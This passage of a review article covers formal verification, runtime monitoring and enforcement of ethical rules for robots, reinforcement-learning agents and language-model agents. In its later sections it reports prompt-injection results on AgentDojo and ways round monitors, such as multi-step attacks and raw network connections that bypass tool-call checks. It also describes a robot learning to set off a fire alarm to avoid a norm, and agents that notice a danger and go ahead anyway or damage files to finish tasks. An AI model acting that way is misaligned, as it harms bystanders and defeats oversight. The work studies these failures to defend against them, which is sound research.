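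Each of these entries looks reasonable, and someone asked to approve them probably would have. A test of a specific case exposes the mistake by checking whether the home evacuates whenever there is a fire, day or night. Dennis and Fisher recommend such tests alongside proofs that the decision rule works as designed.

They disagreed for some time about the right repair. They now lean towards treating the lights as neutral and the energy use as a further consequence of the lights, so that the bad effect is no longer a means to anything. In the simplified model they publish, this isn't enough to satisfy the principle, which also requires an action to have some intended good consequence. The model lists only two intended consequences, the lights coming on and people leaving the house, and gives neither a positive value. It would also need to include that the evacuation is intended to make people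 safe.

### Putting a number on the risk

A proof that a violation can never happen is often impossible, because wheels slip and people do unexpected things. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM instead calculate how likely a violation is.

Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip one time in ten, in which case it stays where it is for that step. Let $v(m, k)$ be the probability that it misses the deadline when it still needs $m$ moves and has $k$ steps left. Then

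$$v(m, k) = 0.9\,v(m-1,\, k-1) + 0.1\,v(m,\, k-1)$$

where $v$ is 0 once no moves are needed, and 1 if time runs out first. From the middle cell the robot needs one move and has two steps, so it fails only if it slips twice, with probability 0.01. From the left-hand cell it needs two moves in two steps, and the probability is 0.19. If the specification allows a 5 per cent risk, the robot meets it from the middle cell and breaks it from the left-hand one.

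The answer is exact for the model, but its accuracy in practice depends on the model's numbers. If the wheels actually slip one time in five, the correct figure is 0.36 instead of 0.19.

Modellers often have no defensible probabilities for how people will behave. They can then leave people's moves unspecified, and the model checker finds the highest probability of a violation that any behaviour could produce. This is a true upper bound within the model, but it can be uninformative. In the grid with the hole, the bound for human 2 would be 1, since some sequence of steps takes human 2 into the hole. The figure of 0.71875 therefore depends as much on the assumption that humans move on the toss of a coin as on the engine.

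Researchers have also extended model checking to learned behaviour. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) check whether a learner has the right obligations and modify its policy to meet them.

### Checking recorded decisions

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) combine operators for obligation and permission with operators for time. They apply this logic to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and to a system that approves loans. They write five properties for each system and use Z3, an automatic solver, to test them on public data sets. COMPAS fails three and the loan system fails two, and they conclude from this that neither system is ethical.

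According to the paper, the test covers recorded decisions, not the workings of either system. It is closer to an audit of past conduct than a proof about what the system will do next. The paper reports no running times.

More seriously, several formulas don't match their descriptions. Forbidding "if p then q" means requiring p to be true and q to be false, since that is the only case in which the conditional is false.

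| Intended rule | What the formula forbids or requires | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Don't label people as reoffenders because of their race | Forbids "if African-American, then labelled" | Everyone must be African-American and not labelled |
| Don't base loan decisions on gender | Forbids "if female, then approved" | Every applicant must be a woman whose loan is refused |
| Give every loan applicant a decision | Requires "approved or not approved" | Nothing, since this is always true |

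A data set containing one white defendant or one male applicant would violate the first two formulas, even if the system were fair. The loan system satisfies the right to appeal, but this result is no more informative, because the program defines "may appeal" as "was refused".

One of the failures is informative. In the loan data, some applicants with similar incomes and credit scores received different decisions, which breaks a rule that similar people should be treated alike. Priya T.V. and Rao attribute this to gender, but the formula doesn't include gender, so the failure shows that the decisions were inconsistent but not why. To test whether race or gender affected a decision, they would need to compare it with the decision for an otherwise identical person of a different race or gender, which requires either access to the system or a causal model.

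*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses the same kind of logic for a study that links people's financial data to their mental health. The rules come from an ethics review and a data protection assessment.

### Larger models and weaker questions

In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, a 2025 conference paper, Ghosh and Smith also model an uncrewed aircraft, which has to taxi and take off among obstacles such as vehicles and buildings. The designer labels actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and an algorithm deletes the transitions that involve forbidden ones. Ghosh and Smith then used a model checker to answer six questions about the reduced model, in versions with 3 to 40 obstacles. Each answer took about 40 to 116 milliseconds, and going from 3 obstacles to 40 increased the time by at most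 a third.

The speed is encouraging, but five of the six questions are only about whether some path exists, such as one on which the aircraft eventually takes off. Finding such a path shows that take-off is possible, not that the aircraft will manage it safely. The only question about all paths is whether the aircraft ever travels 250 metres. Protecting the people in those vehicles would require checking that the aircraft avoids the vehicles on every path, and none of the six questions covers this. The deletion step may guarantee it, but only for actions that the designer remembered to forbid. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), a sequel, adds changing surroundings and several agents.

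Drechsler and Plump propose using formal rules while an AI system is still learning, both to generate training examples and feedback and to filter the system's actions. So far they have written a short C program that compares two actions property by property, starting with the most important, and stops at the first difference. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so if an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks a lie above an answer that endangers the person's life, without needing a special exception for lying to attackers.

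They demonstrate the program on a few examples, but they haven't trained a model with it or formally verified the program itself, so it adds a design but no new proof. The examples also don't show two consequences of the design. First, non-discrimination is a "hard" rule, which the program checks before everything else, so if the only way to save a life involved discriminating against someone, the program would let the person die. Second, the program counts the properties an action violates and not the people it affects, so it treats endangering one person and endangering ten as equal.

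When two actions come out equal, the program reports that its rules don't settle the choice. The 2015 engine had no such step, so the rule about distance determined the robot's first move. If the engine had reported a tie, someone could at least have asked whether one of those squares was a better place to stand. But in practice a robot faces ties at almost every step, and Drechsler and Plump allow a non-ethical objective to settle them, which could send the robot to the same corner.

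Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary internal workings of language models with current techniques. They suggest checking the points where a model acts on something outside itself, such as its calls to other software.

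## What can a monitor detect or prevent while the agent acts?

A program at those points can read every action the agent takes without knowing how the agent chose it. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) argues that agents that learn or work among other agents that come and go need such checks, because nobody can foresee every situation before deployment. But a monitor can read only the trace, and some other-regarding constraints depend on information the trace does not contain.

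### What a single trace can show

A monitor for the corridor rule needs four states. Each cell of the table gives the state it moves to next.

| Current state | Corridor clear | Blocked, she is waiting | Blocked, she is not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Two steps left | Idle |
| Two steps left | Idle | One step left | One step left |
| One step left | Idle | Breach | Breach |
| Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |

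If she is waiting and the corridor is blocked at steps 3, 4 and 5, the monitor reports a breach at step 5, and nothing that happens later can undo the breach. The monitor can never certify that the robot will always keep the rule while the robot is still working, because the robot may break the rule later.

A monitor can confirm "she eventually gets through" as soon as she does, but no finite trace can refute it, because she might still get through at the next step. "Whenever she waits, she eventually gets through" can't be refuted for the same reason, and it can't be confirmed either, because she may come back and wait again. A designer who wants an alarm has to choose a deadline, say 60 steps, even though nothing important changes between step 60 and step 61.

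The requirement "she is no worse off than if the robot had stayed away" raises a different problem, because it compares two traces and only one of them happened. Suppose two buildings produce identical logs, which show that the robot blocked the corridor and she missed her appointment. Neither log records whether the lift at the far end was working. It was working in the first building but out of order in the second, where she would have missed the appointment anyway. On the comparative account of harm, the robot harmed her only in the first building, so no program that reads only the log can give the correct verdict for both.

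A sensor on the lift would separate these two cases, but the monitor would still need a causal model to work out what she would have done if the robot had stayed in its dock. Without the sensor, it could report at most the 90 per cent probability of harm calculated earlier. Harm in this sense is therefore not a property of one trace, and a monitor's verdict on it can be no better than its causal model.

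Costantini proposes that agents check only the conditions their designer considers relevant, at a frequency the designer can set. This saves computing time but can miss a breach. For example, a monitor that checks the corridor only at steps 3 and 6 misses the breach described above if the robot leaves at step 6.

### Acting before the deadline

To prevent the breach at step 5, an enforcer has to make the robot move by step 4 at the latest. Step 4 is soon enough from the middle cell, which is one move from the bay. From the left-hand cell, the robot needs two moves and has to start by step 3. The enforcer therefore compares the number of steps left with the number of moves the robot needs, and overrides any action that would leave too few steps. The monitor provides the number of steps left, but the number of moves needed comes from a model of the robot and the building.

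Waiting until the last moment interferes least with the robot's plans, but a single error can then cause a breach. If the wheels slip one time in ten, as before, waiting from step 3 to step 4 in the middle cell raises the risk of a breach from 1 to 10 per cent.

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Usually, software computes the shield from a temporal-logic formula before the agent starts work. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this approach with its own method. For the corridor, the software would pair every position of the robot with every state of the monitor and mark the breaches as unsafe. It would then mark every pair from which the robot might be unable to avoid a marked pair, and repeat this until no more pairs qualified. While the agent acts, the shield removes any action that could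 lead to a marked pair, and the agent chooses among the rest.

With the bay, the only marked pair besides the breaches is the left-hand cell with one step remaining, so the shield rarely interferes. Without the bay, the robot needs three moves to get out of the left-hand cell, and the wheelchair user might arrive just as it enters. The shield would then keep the robot out of that cell even when the building was empty, so the robot could never cross the corridor.

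A shield can protect people while the agent is still learning, when it would otherwise try harmful actions to discover their rewards. But its protection, like a proof, depends on the model being accurate. If the model includes the bay as an exit but boxes are blocking it, the shield will let the robot wait even though it can't exit there.

### A theorem prover in the control loop

A shield built from a temporal formula can't express duties that arise when another duty is breached, and it must be recomputed when the rules change. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues proposed an alternative in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their supervisor checks the available actions at each step with a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule's conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.

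They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, collects 97 food pellets and avoids two ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two squares to the north. The supervisor works as follows:

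1. It writes the positions, and the fact that the ghost is scared, as facts in the logic.
2. It adds definitions that connect these facts to the norm. A ghost within one square of the place Pac-Man would move to is "in range", and moving towards a scared ghost in range counts as eating it.
3. The prover combines the definitions with the norm and derives that Pac-Man must not move north.
4. The supervisor removes "north" from the list, and the learned policy picks the remaining action with the highest expected score.

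Treating every possible collision as a violation is deliberately cautious, since the ghost may move away. The logical theory rarely had more than 50 rules, and the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average. The norms are separate from the learned policy, so a designer can change them without retraining the agent.

The 2022 paper reports batches of 1,000 games. All the agents in the table had learned to hunt ghosts.

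| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no supervisor) | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Don't eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Don't eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | about 790, all orange |
| Don't eat ghosts or go near power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Don't eat ghosts or enter the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man scored fewer points but won almost as often. Most of the remaining violations occurred when two scared ghosts trapped Pac-Man in a passage. Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man has no compliant action only in this position and in a dead end with a ghost at its entrance. The supervisor looks only one action ahead, so it lets Pac-Man walk into such places, much as the consequence engine let its robot drive to the wrong corner. A shield would look further ahead, but when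 ghosts move randomly, there may be few squares in the maze that it could guarantee are safe.

Keeping Pac-Man away from the power pellets prevented every violation but made it play very badly. The policy was trained without this norm, so it kept ranking a forbidden move first. When the supervisor removed that move, the next-best choice was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost ate it. The stricter norm in the last row also put some of the food out of reach, so Pac-Man could not win.

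In an earlier batch of 100 games, Pac-Man ate a blue ghost in a move that the supervisor had judged compliant. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, but it was by the time they met. Any enforcer that approves an action based on the present state can fail this way if the state changes before the action takes effect.

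### When every action breaks a norm

If no action complies, the supervisor selects the lesser evil. For each action, it assumes that the action is obligatory and runs the prover again. The action's score is the number of rules that apply minus the number that this assumption defeats. The supervisor keeps the action with the highest score, and the policy breaks ties. The procedure took 46 milliseconds on average.

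The method can handle duties that take effect when another norm is violated. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They reran a recorded position in which Pac-Man could not avoid risking a violation. Moving east or west now broke two norms and standing still broke one, so the supervisor recommended standing still. The added norm has the same form as the robot's duty to hold the lift when it hasn't cleared the corridor in time.

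Comparing wrongs by counting broken rules can let a minor norm written as two rules outweigh a serious one written as one. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) instead let whoever writes the norms rank them. Their software first minimises violations at the highest level and uses lower levels only to break ties. Within a level, it adds up the weights of the violated norms. In one example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner when a child needs to go to hospital, and the duty to the child ranks higher. The researchers also used the method to filter Pac-Man's actions and report similar performance with ethically preferable results.

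The number of violations is also a poor measure of what happens to the ghosts. In one variant, once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, it was free to eat any others for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games it committed 55 violations but ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra points drew the agent into situations where it could not avoid the first violation. That is plausible, but the difference between these 55 violations and the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain vegan norm could easily be chance.

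### Training the agent to comply

An agent might learn to respect the norms without a filter on its actions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the theorem prover during training to penalise every forbidden action. Each agent trained on 9,000 games of a smaller Pac-Man with one ghost, then played 1,000 more.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
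|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Score and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

Training with penalties reduced the number of ghosts eaten by five sixths, but the agent still ate 142 when it was not allowed to eat any. In theory, if some policy always complies, then giving the penalties enough weight guarantees that the best policy complies too. The supervised agent ate no ghosts, which suggests that complying was possible. The penalised agent had therefore probably not learned the best policy, which is the only one the guarantee covers.

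The combination worked best. An agent that has learned to avoid forbidden actions rarely needs the supervisor to intervene, so it doesn't get stuck as often. (The one ghost it ate was another collision on a power pellet.)

The penalty was the same for every violation, so this kind of training can't teach an agent to make amends. If the robot has failed to clear the corridor, it loses as much for holding the lift as for driving off. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) proposes a supplement called violation counting.

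A restraining bolt, a similar device for rules about time, gives a reinforcement learner extra reward for keeping to a temporal-logic formula. The name comes from *Star Wars*, where, as Costantini explains, the bolt limits a droid to behaviour its owners find acceptable. For the corridor, the learner would also need to observe the monitor's state, because whether it earns the reward depends on how long the blockage has lasted.

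Rewarding compliance can backfire, because a robot that earns a point each time it clears the corridor on schedule can earn more by blocking the wheelchair user more often. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises violations instead, and applies the method to exceptions, deadlines and duties that arise when another rule is broken. Whether it is used to reward or to penalise, the formula affects what the agent learns but doesn't block any action after training, so the agent will still break the rule if a delivery is valuable enough or training stops too early.

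Learning agents can also find ways around a norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose the corridor rule has an exception for fire alarms. A robot that can set off the alarm might learn to do so whenever the wheelchair user is in its way, and a monitor would detect no violation.

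The same thesis presents π-NoCCHIO, a training pipeline in which software advisors supervise the learner. The advisors represent different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and hold arguments about when a norm applies. For example, a medical emergency might override a ban on speeding, and a crowded street might reinstate it. Writing these arguments by hand would be slow, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts them automatically. Alcaraz has run the pipeline in simulated taxi worlds and leaves formal guarantees to future work.

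### Enforcing SLEEC rules on a robot

The SLEEC rules that experts write for care robots can also be enforced while the robot acts. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) translates them into an abstract state machine, a set of "if … then" updates that a program can execute directly. One component turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is asleep". The state machine then determines what the robot must do, and another component sends the robot tasks that override its current plans.

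One test of the enforcer used nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals. A small wheeled robot received 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions in place of its own sensor data, and the enforcer issued the expected instructions every time. An instruction took 76 milliseconds on average to reach the robot, and 104 at most. That delay hardly matters for a robot in a corridor, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about a metre in 76 milliseconds. The measurement excludes any time the robot needs to reach a state in which it can safely change tasks.

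Across 110 artificial rule sets, the time the state machine needed grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the biggest in the earlier literature.

The perfect score shows that the software follows the translation, but the translation itself can be wrong. De Sanctis and colleagues adopt Troquard and colleagues' reading of "unless", so an exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply too. Their mealtime rule for a patient who isn't ready to eat has three exceptions:

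- If the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes them.
- If the patient is in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
- If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts a nurse.

Under this reading, the third exception applies only to patients in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk gets a reminder to eat. The tests couldn't reveal this because the expected answers came from the same reading. De Sanctis and colleagues defend a similar order in their exercise rule, where the robot should encourage a patient before it calls a nurse, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming. This is reasonable if that programming exists, but the test didn't include it.

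They also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot, but that prototype doesn't yet implement deadlines, so it can't enforce the corridor rule. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies the same translation to the firefighting drone's alarm rule.

### Limits on how groups are treated

A monitor can check some constraints about other people by counting, without a causal model. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, consider a program that accepts or rejects applicants from two groups, one at a time. After a fixed number of decisions, the groups' acceptance rates must differ by no more than a set limit. The monitor, called a shield, sees each applicant's group and the program's recommendation, and can overrule the recommendation but incurs a penalty for doing so.

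To decide when to overrule, it works backwards from the last decision. Let $n$ stand for four counts, namely how many people from each group have applied and how many the shield has accepted. The lowest expected cost from that point on is

$$v(n) = \sum_x \theta(x)\,\min\{\,v(n_{\text{follow}}),\; c_x + v(n_{\text{overrule}})\,\}$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next case is $x$, $c_x$ is the cost of overruling the program in that case, and the two subscripts mark the counts after each choice. At the end, $v$ is zero if the rates are within the limit and infinite if they aren't. An infinite cost can't be outweighed by savings elsewhere, so this is a true constraint and not a price. If the estimate of $\theta$ is wrong, the shield may overrule more often than necessary, but it still meets the limit.

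Suppose there are ten applicants, and the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points. After nine decisions, the shield has accepted three of five people from group A and two of four from group B. If the last applicant is from group A, accepting them would put the rates at 67 and 50 per cent, so the shield must reject them. If they are from group B, rejecting them would put the rates at 60 and 40 per cent, so it must accept them. The decision depends only on the last applicant's group and the earlier decisions. Because the constraint protects groups, an individual can lose a place because of who applied earlier.

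In tests on four public data sets, including credit and criminal-justice records, programs without a shield broke the limit in 44 per cent of cases, while programs with a shield never broke it. Computing the shield for 100 decisions took about a second. At a limit of 10 points, the average loss of accuracy was below 9 per cent in every setting. Another standard, equal opportunity, compares acceptance rates only among people who turn out to have deserved acceptance. Unshielded programs failed it in 65 per cent of cases. Shields prevented every failure, but in two of the seven settings they reduced accuracy by more than 50 per cent.

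The guarantee applies to one run of fixed length, and runs that are each fair can be unfair when combined. Suppose that in one period 1 person from group A and 99 from group B apply, and the shield rejects them all. In the next period 99 from group A and 1 from group B apply, and it accepts them all. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal in each period, but over both periods the shield accepts 99 per cent of applicants from group A and 1 per cent of those from group B.

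Cano and colleagues tested ways to stay within the limit over ten consecutive periods. Reusing the same shield in each period kept acceptance rates within the limit in 96 per cent of runs. Computing a new shield each period from all the decisions so far kept them within the limit in every run, and always met the equal-opportunity standard too. However, the proof for this method assumes that enough people from each group apply, which was true only about half the time in the equal-opportunity tests. When too few apply, the shield stops intervening.

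## How well can these constraints be specified and checked for language-model agents?

A language-model agent can write any email or run any command, whereas a fairness shield has only two actions, accept and reject. But the agent affects the world mainly through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "send this text to this address", that ordinary software carries out. Designers therefore check each call before it runs instead of modelling how the agent chose it.

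### From a policy to a verdict

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) formalises a rule that protects people an agent doesn't work for. In the paper's simulation, an agent helps a military medical team evacuate casualties by planning flights, contacting hospitals and handling records. Under its policy, the agent needs authority for a casualty to share that person's record, and may share it only with facilities that have a medical-sharing agreement.

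The first condition becomes a formula about a map of computers and the data channels between them. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\forall r\;\forall c:\ \text{identifies}(r) \wedge \text{on}(r,c) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{outside}(c) \wedge \neg\,\text{leadsOutside}(c)$$

Every computer that holds a record identifying a casualty must be inside the agreement, and no chain of open channels may lead from it to a computer outside the agreement. The second condition is that before an action brings a record within an organisation's reach, someone must have authorised that release within a set period.

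Suppose a record is on a coalition hospital's computer, and the agent asks to open a channel from there to a partner organisation with no agreement.

1. The software intercepts the call and tries it out on a copy of the map.
2. It looks up each predicate. The record has a label marking it as one that identifies a casualty, and the new channel leads outside the agreement.
3. The formula is false, so the software refuses the call and reports which clause the call would have broken.

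The channel stays closed and the record never moves.

An agent can break some clauses only by making several calls. For example, an aircraft that displays the protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. An agent could obtain the marking, plan a route across the front line, mention ammunition in the free-text part of the cargo list, and then order the crossing. Each call is permissible by itself, so a checker that keeps no record of earlier calls would allow all four. In simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, checking place, time and text together stopped every attack, with no false alarms observed. A substantial share of attacks succeeded when they used only one or two of the three checks.

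### Predicates that need a judge

A program can easily read the label on a casualty record, but the label may be wrong. If the agent writes a summary, labels it anonymous and leaves a name in it, a checker can find the error only by reading the text. In practice, the checker is often another language model.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) combines exact and judged predicates in a rule for an AI assistant that serves a man called Alex and also answers his colleagues. The rule blocks an answer if it comes from Alex's personal agent, goes to someone else's agent, and explains why he is unavailable. A program can check the first two conditions from the agents' names, but a language model has to judge the third. In the demonstration, Alex's manager asked whether he was free that week. The assistant's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments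 and stress over a failed client pitch, so the software blocked it. The second draft gave only times, and the software delivered it.

Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the judging model could miss a cleverly worded answer, and that its error rate under attack is an open problem. Another of their rules lets project data go to a client only if the log contains a vice-president's approval. The agent can't get round that rule by rewording, but the rule doesn't check whether the approval was wise.

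A judging model can also block actions that should be allowed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compares exact rules with a second language model that judged every call against the same written procedures. The test set, SOPBench, covers seven customer-service settings such as banks and hospitals. Both methods blocked 98 per cent of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed 90 per cent of permitted tasks under the exact rules and only 24 per cent under the judge. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a current model would probably be a better judge.

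### What the rule systems can express

AgentSpec (2025) is the simplest of three recent systems. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition on the current situation, and a response. Palumbo and colleagues class its enforcement as deterministic but say that AgentSpec can't trace causes through earlier messages or across several agents.

The FORGE system records which events may have influenced which others and checks agents' actions against rules written in Datalog, a database language built from if-then statements. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data, even if that dependence passes through any number of messages, files and agents. FORGE guarantees that an action its rules deny never runs, provided that the software intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are accurate. An agent that opens a raw network connection,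 for instance, bypasses the check.

Xiao and colleagues point out that a FORGE rule can require an event before an action but not after it. Their system, ContrAgent, uses temporal logic, so it can require that a confirmation eventually follow every refund. The robot's duty to hold the lift after missing its deadline also has this form. ContrAgent can remind the agent of an outstanding duty and record a failure if the session ends first, but it can't make the agent act. Each contract also separates what the agent must do from what its surroundings must provide, so a report can show whether the agent overpaid a refund or the payment service supplied the wrong limit.

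The table gives results from both papers. AgentDojo is a test set in which emails and documents contain instructions meant to divert the agent from its user's task.

| Test | Failures without the rules | Failures with the rules | Legitimate tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, AgentDojo | 14.1% of attacks succeed | 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% |
| FORGE, drug-safety database | 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials | 0 | 15 of 15, 15 of 15 |
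| ContrAgent, AgentDojo | 47.7% of attacks succeed | 11.1% | 72.6%, 71.8% |
| ContrAgent, SOPBench | 68% of forbidden tasks not blocked | 2% | 91%, 90% |

The two AgentDojo rows don't show which system is better. Both used GPT-4o, but the FORGE agent already had a simple defence that repeats the user's request, while ContrAgent's figures come from replaying old logs up to the first blocked call. ContrAgent's list of legitimate recipients also came partly from the test set's reference solutions, which no real deployment would have, so its low false-alarm rate on AgentDojo is probably optimistic. On SOPBench logs from 23 models, ContrAgent raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of safe runs for 19 models and on 4.5 per cent for the model with the highest rate.

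Exact checks take little time. FORGE's median decision took under a millisecond, and ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo. Blocking a call can also help the agent. In airline customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, because the agents corrected their mistakes after calls were blocked.

The evidence for AgentSpec here is thinner. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90 per cent of cases with coding agents. They also argue that no single check can be enough, because some facts become available only later. For example, a care robot's plan to visit three patients may comply with every instruction, but the robot may arrive to find a clinical procedure under way in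 one of the rooms.

Most of these tests measure whether an agent follows an organisation's rules, not whether it harms anyone. In another customer-service test, Xiao and colleagues found that 97 to 99 per cent of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

### Harm that no single page contains

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for harm to people. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots receives a routine request, such as booking a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. According to her client record, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, and Mei takes no part in the conversation.

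The test set has 150 such pairs of facts. Each pair appears in four scenarios, which differ in where the agent can find the fact about the person. Every scenario also has a harmless version, in which the tub is at 32 °C, and a version in which the user states the danger in one sentence of the instruction. The website's log shows whether the agent confirmed the dangerous booking, so no model has to judge the outcome. Zhou and colleagues ran 11 models in 17 configurations. "Thinking" means that the model reasons in writing before it acts.

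| Agent | Confirms the harm when only the pages reveal it | Confirms it when the user states it | Completes the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, thinking | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, no thinking | 70.9% | 16.9% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, thinking | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
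| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |

These figures exclude scenarios where the fact about the person is in an email that the task doesn't require reading. An earlier build of the DeepSeek model almost never opened that email, and it confirmed the harm in more than 90 per cent of those runs.

In the other scenarios, the agents nearly always opened the decisive page. When Zhou and colleagues showed thinking models all the relevant pages at once and asked whether to proceed, the models answered "stop" in 90 to 97 per cent of harmful cases. But while carrying out the task, many of them noticed the danger and went ahead anyway. In at least 81 per cent of its harmful runs at its default setting, the DeepSeek model in the table stated the conflict in its written reasoning before it confirmed.

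This failure doesn't seem specific to limits that protect other people. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the earlier DeepSeek build did worse. With thinking on, it broke the budget limits in 92.6 per cent of runs and the matching safety limits in 52.6 per cent. A general instruction to check the screen for dangers lowered that build's harm rate from 50.0 to 28.3 per cent. The rate was 2.1 per cent when the user named the danger.

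A FORGE-style rule could block Mei's booking by comparing the session's temperature with the limit in her record. But someone would have to anticipate the risk of hot tubs during pregnancy, and the record would need a field for the limit. Zhou and colleagues could score the test exactly, because they had written all 150 conditions themselves.

Another option is to show a separate model all the pages just before the agent confirms. The "stop" answers suggest that this would catch most of the harms, but the same models answered "stop" for 9 to 15 per cent of the harmless twins. If 10 in 1,000 bookings were dangerous, a checker that stopped 95 per cent of those and 12 per cent of the rest would catch 9 or 10 dangerous bookings and raise about 119 false alarms.

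### Finished tasks that leave damage

In *SEAM*, completing the request harms the person. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether coding agents damage something else while doing what the user wants. It started from 200 ordinary shell-script tasks. Language models slightly reworded each request and wrote a test for one specific kind of damage. Chen and colleagues kept the versions in which an agent completed the task and also caused the damage, then selected the 150 that judging models rated most highly.

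In one example, the user wants a script that appends the second of two files to the first and works properly when run more than once. The changed request adds that the script should not append the same content again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had never asked it to change.

Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger agents that they had not used to build the set: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol. On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37 per cent without the damage. The share of tasks that an agent completed with damage ranged from 51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol to 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

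Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker agents had already caused damage, so these rates don't measure how often coding agents cause damage in ordinary work. Human reviewers judged four of a sample of 25 tasks invalid, for instance because the user might have expected the outcome. If 16 per cent of all the tasks were invalid and all of those had been counted as damage, the average would still be about 42 per cent. The rates could also miss some damage, because each test checks for only one kind, and only in the final state of the machine.

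The damage here is to files and permissions, and the tests don't record who these belong to. Rules applied at the tool call would also be hard to enforce in this example, because the call may contain only "run this script", and no program can work out in every case what a script will do.

### Checking the log and the environment

An alternative is to look at what the agent has changed. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give an example of why this helps. An agent emails a presentation to a group, as its user asked. The log looks routine, but the group's membership list includes an outsider.

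They gave the same judging model different views of each episode. One judge read only the agent's log. Another could not see the log but could inspect the files, databases or web pages that the agent left behind. A third had both. The test sets were 150 computer-use episodes with human safety labels, 45 file-system tasks and 75 browser tasks. The main judge for the computer-use episodes was a DeepSeek model, and GPT-4.1 judged half of them as well. Of 127 confirmed harms on which the first two judges both gave a verdict:

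| | Log judge found it | Log judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment judge found it | 66 | 33 |
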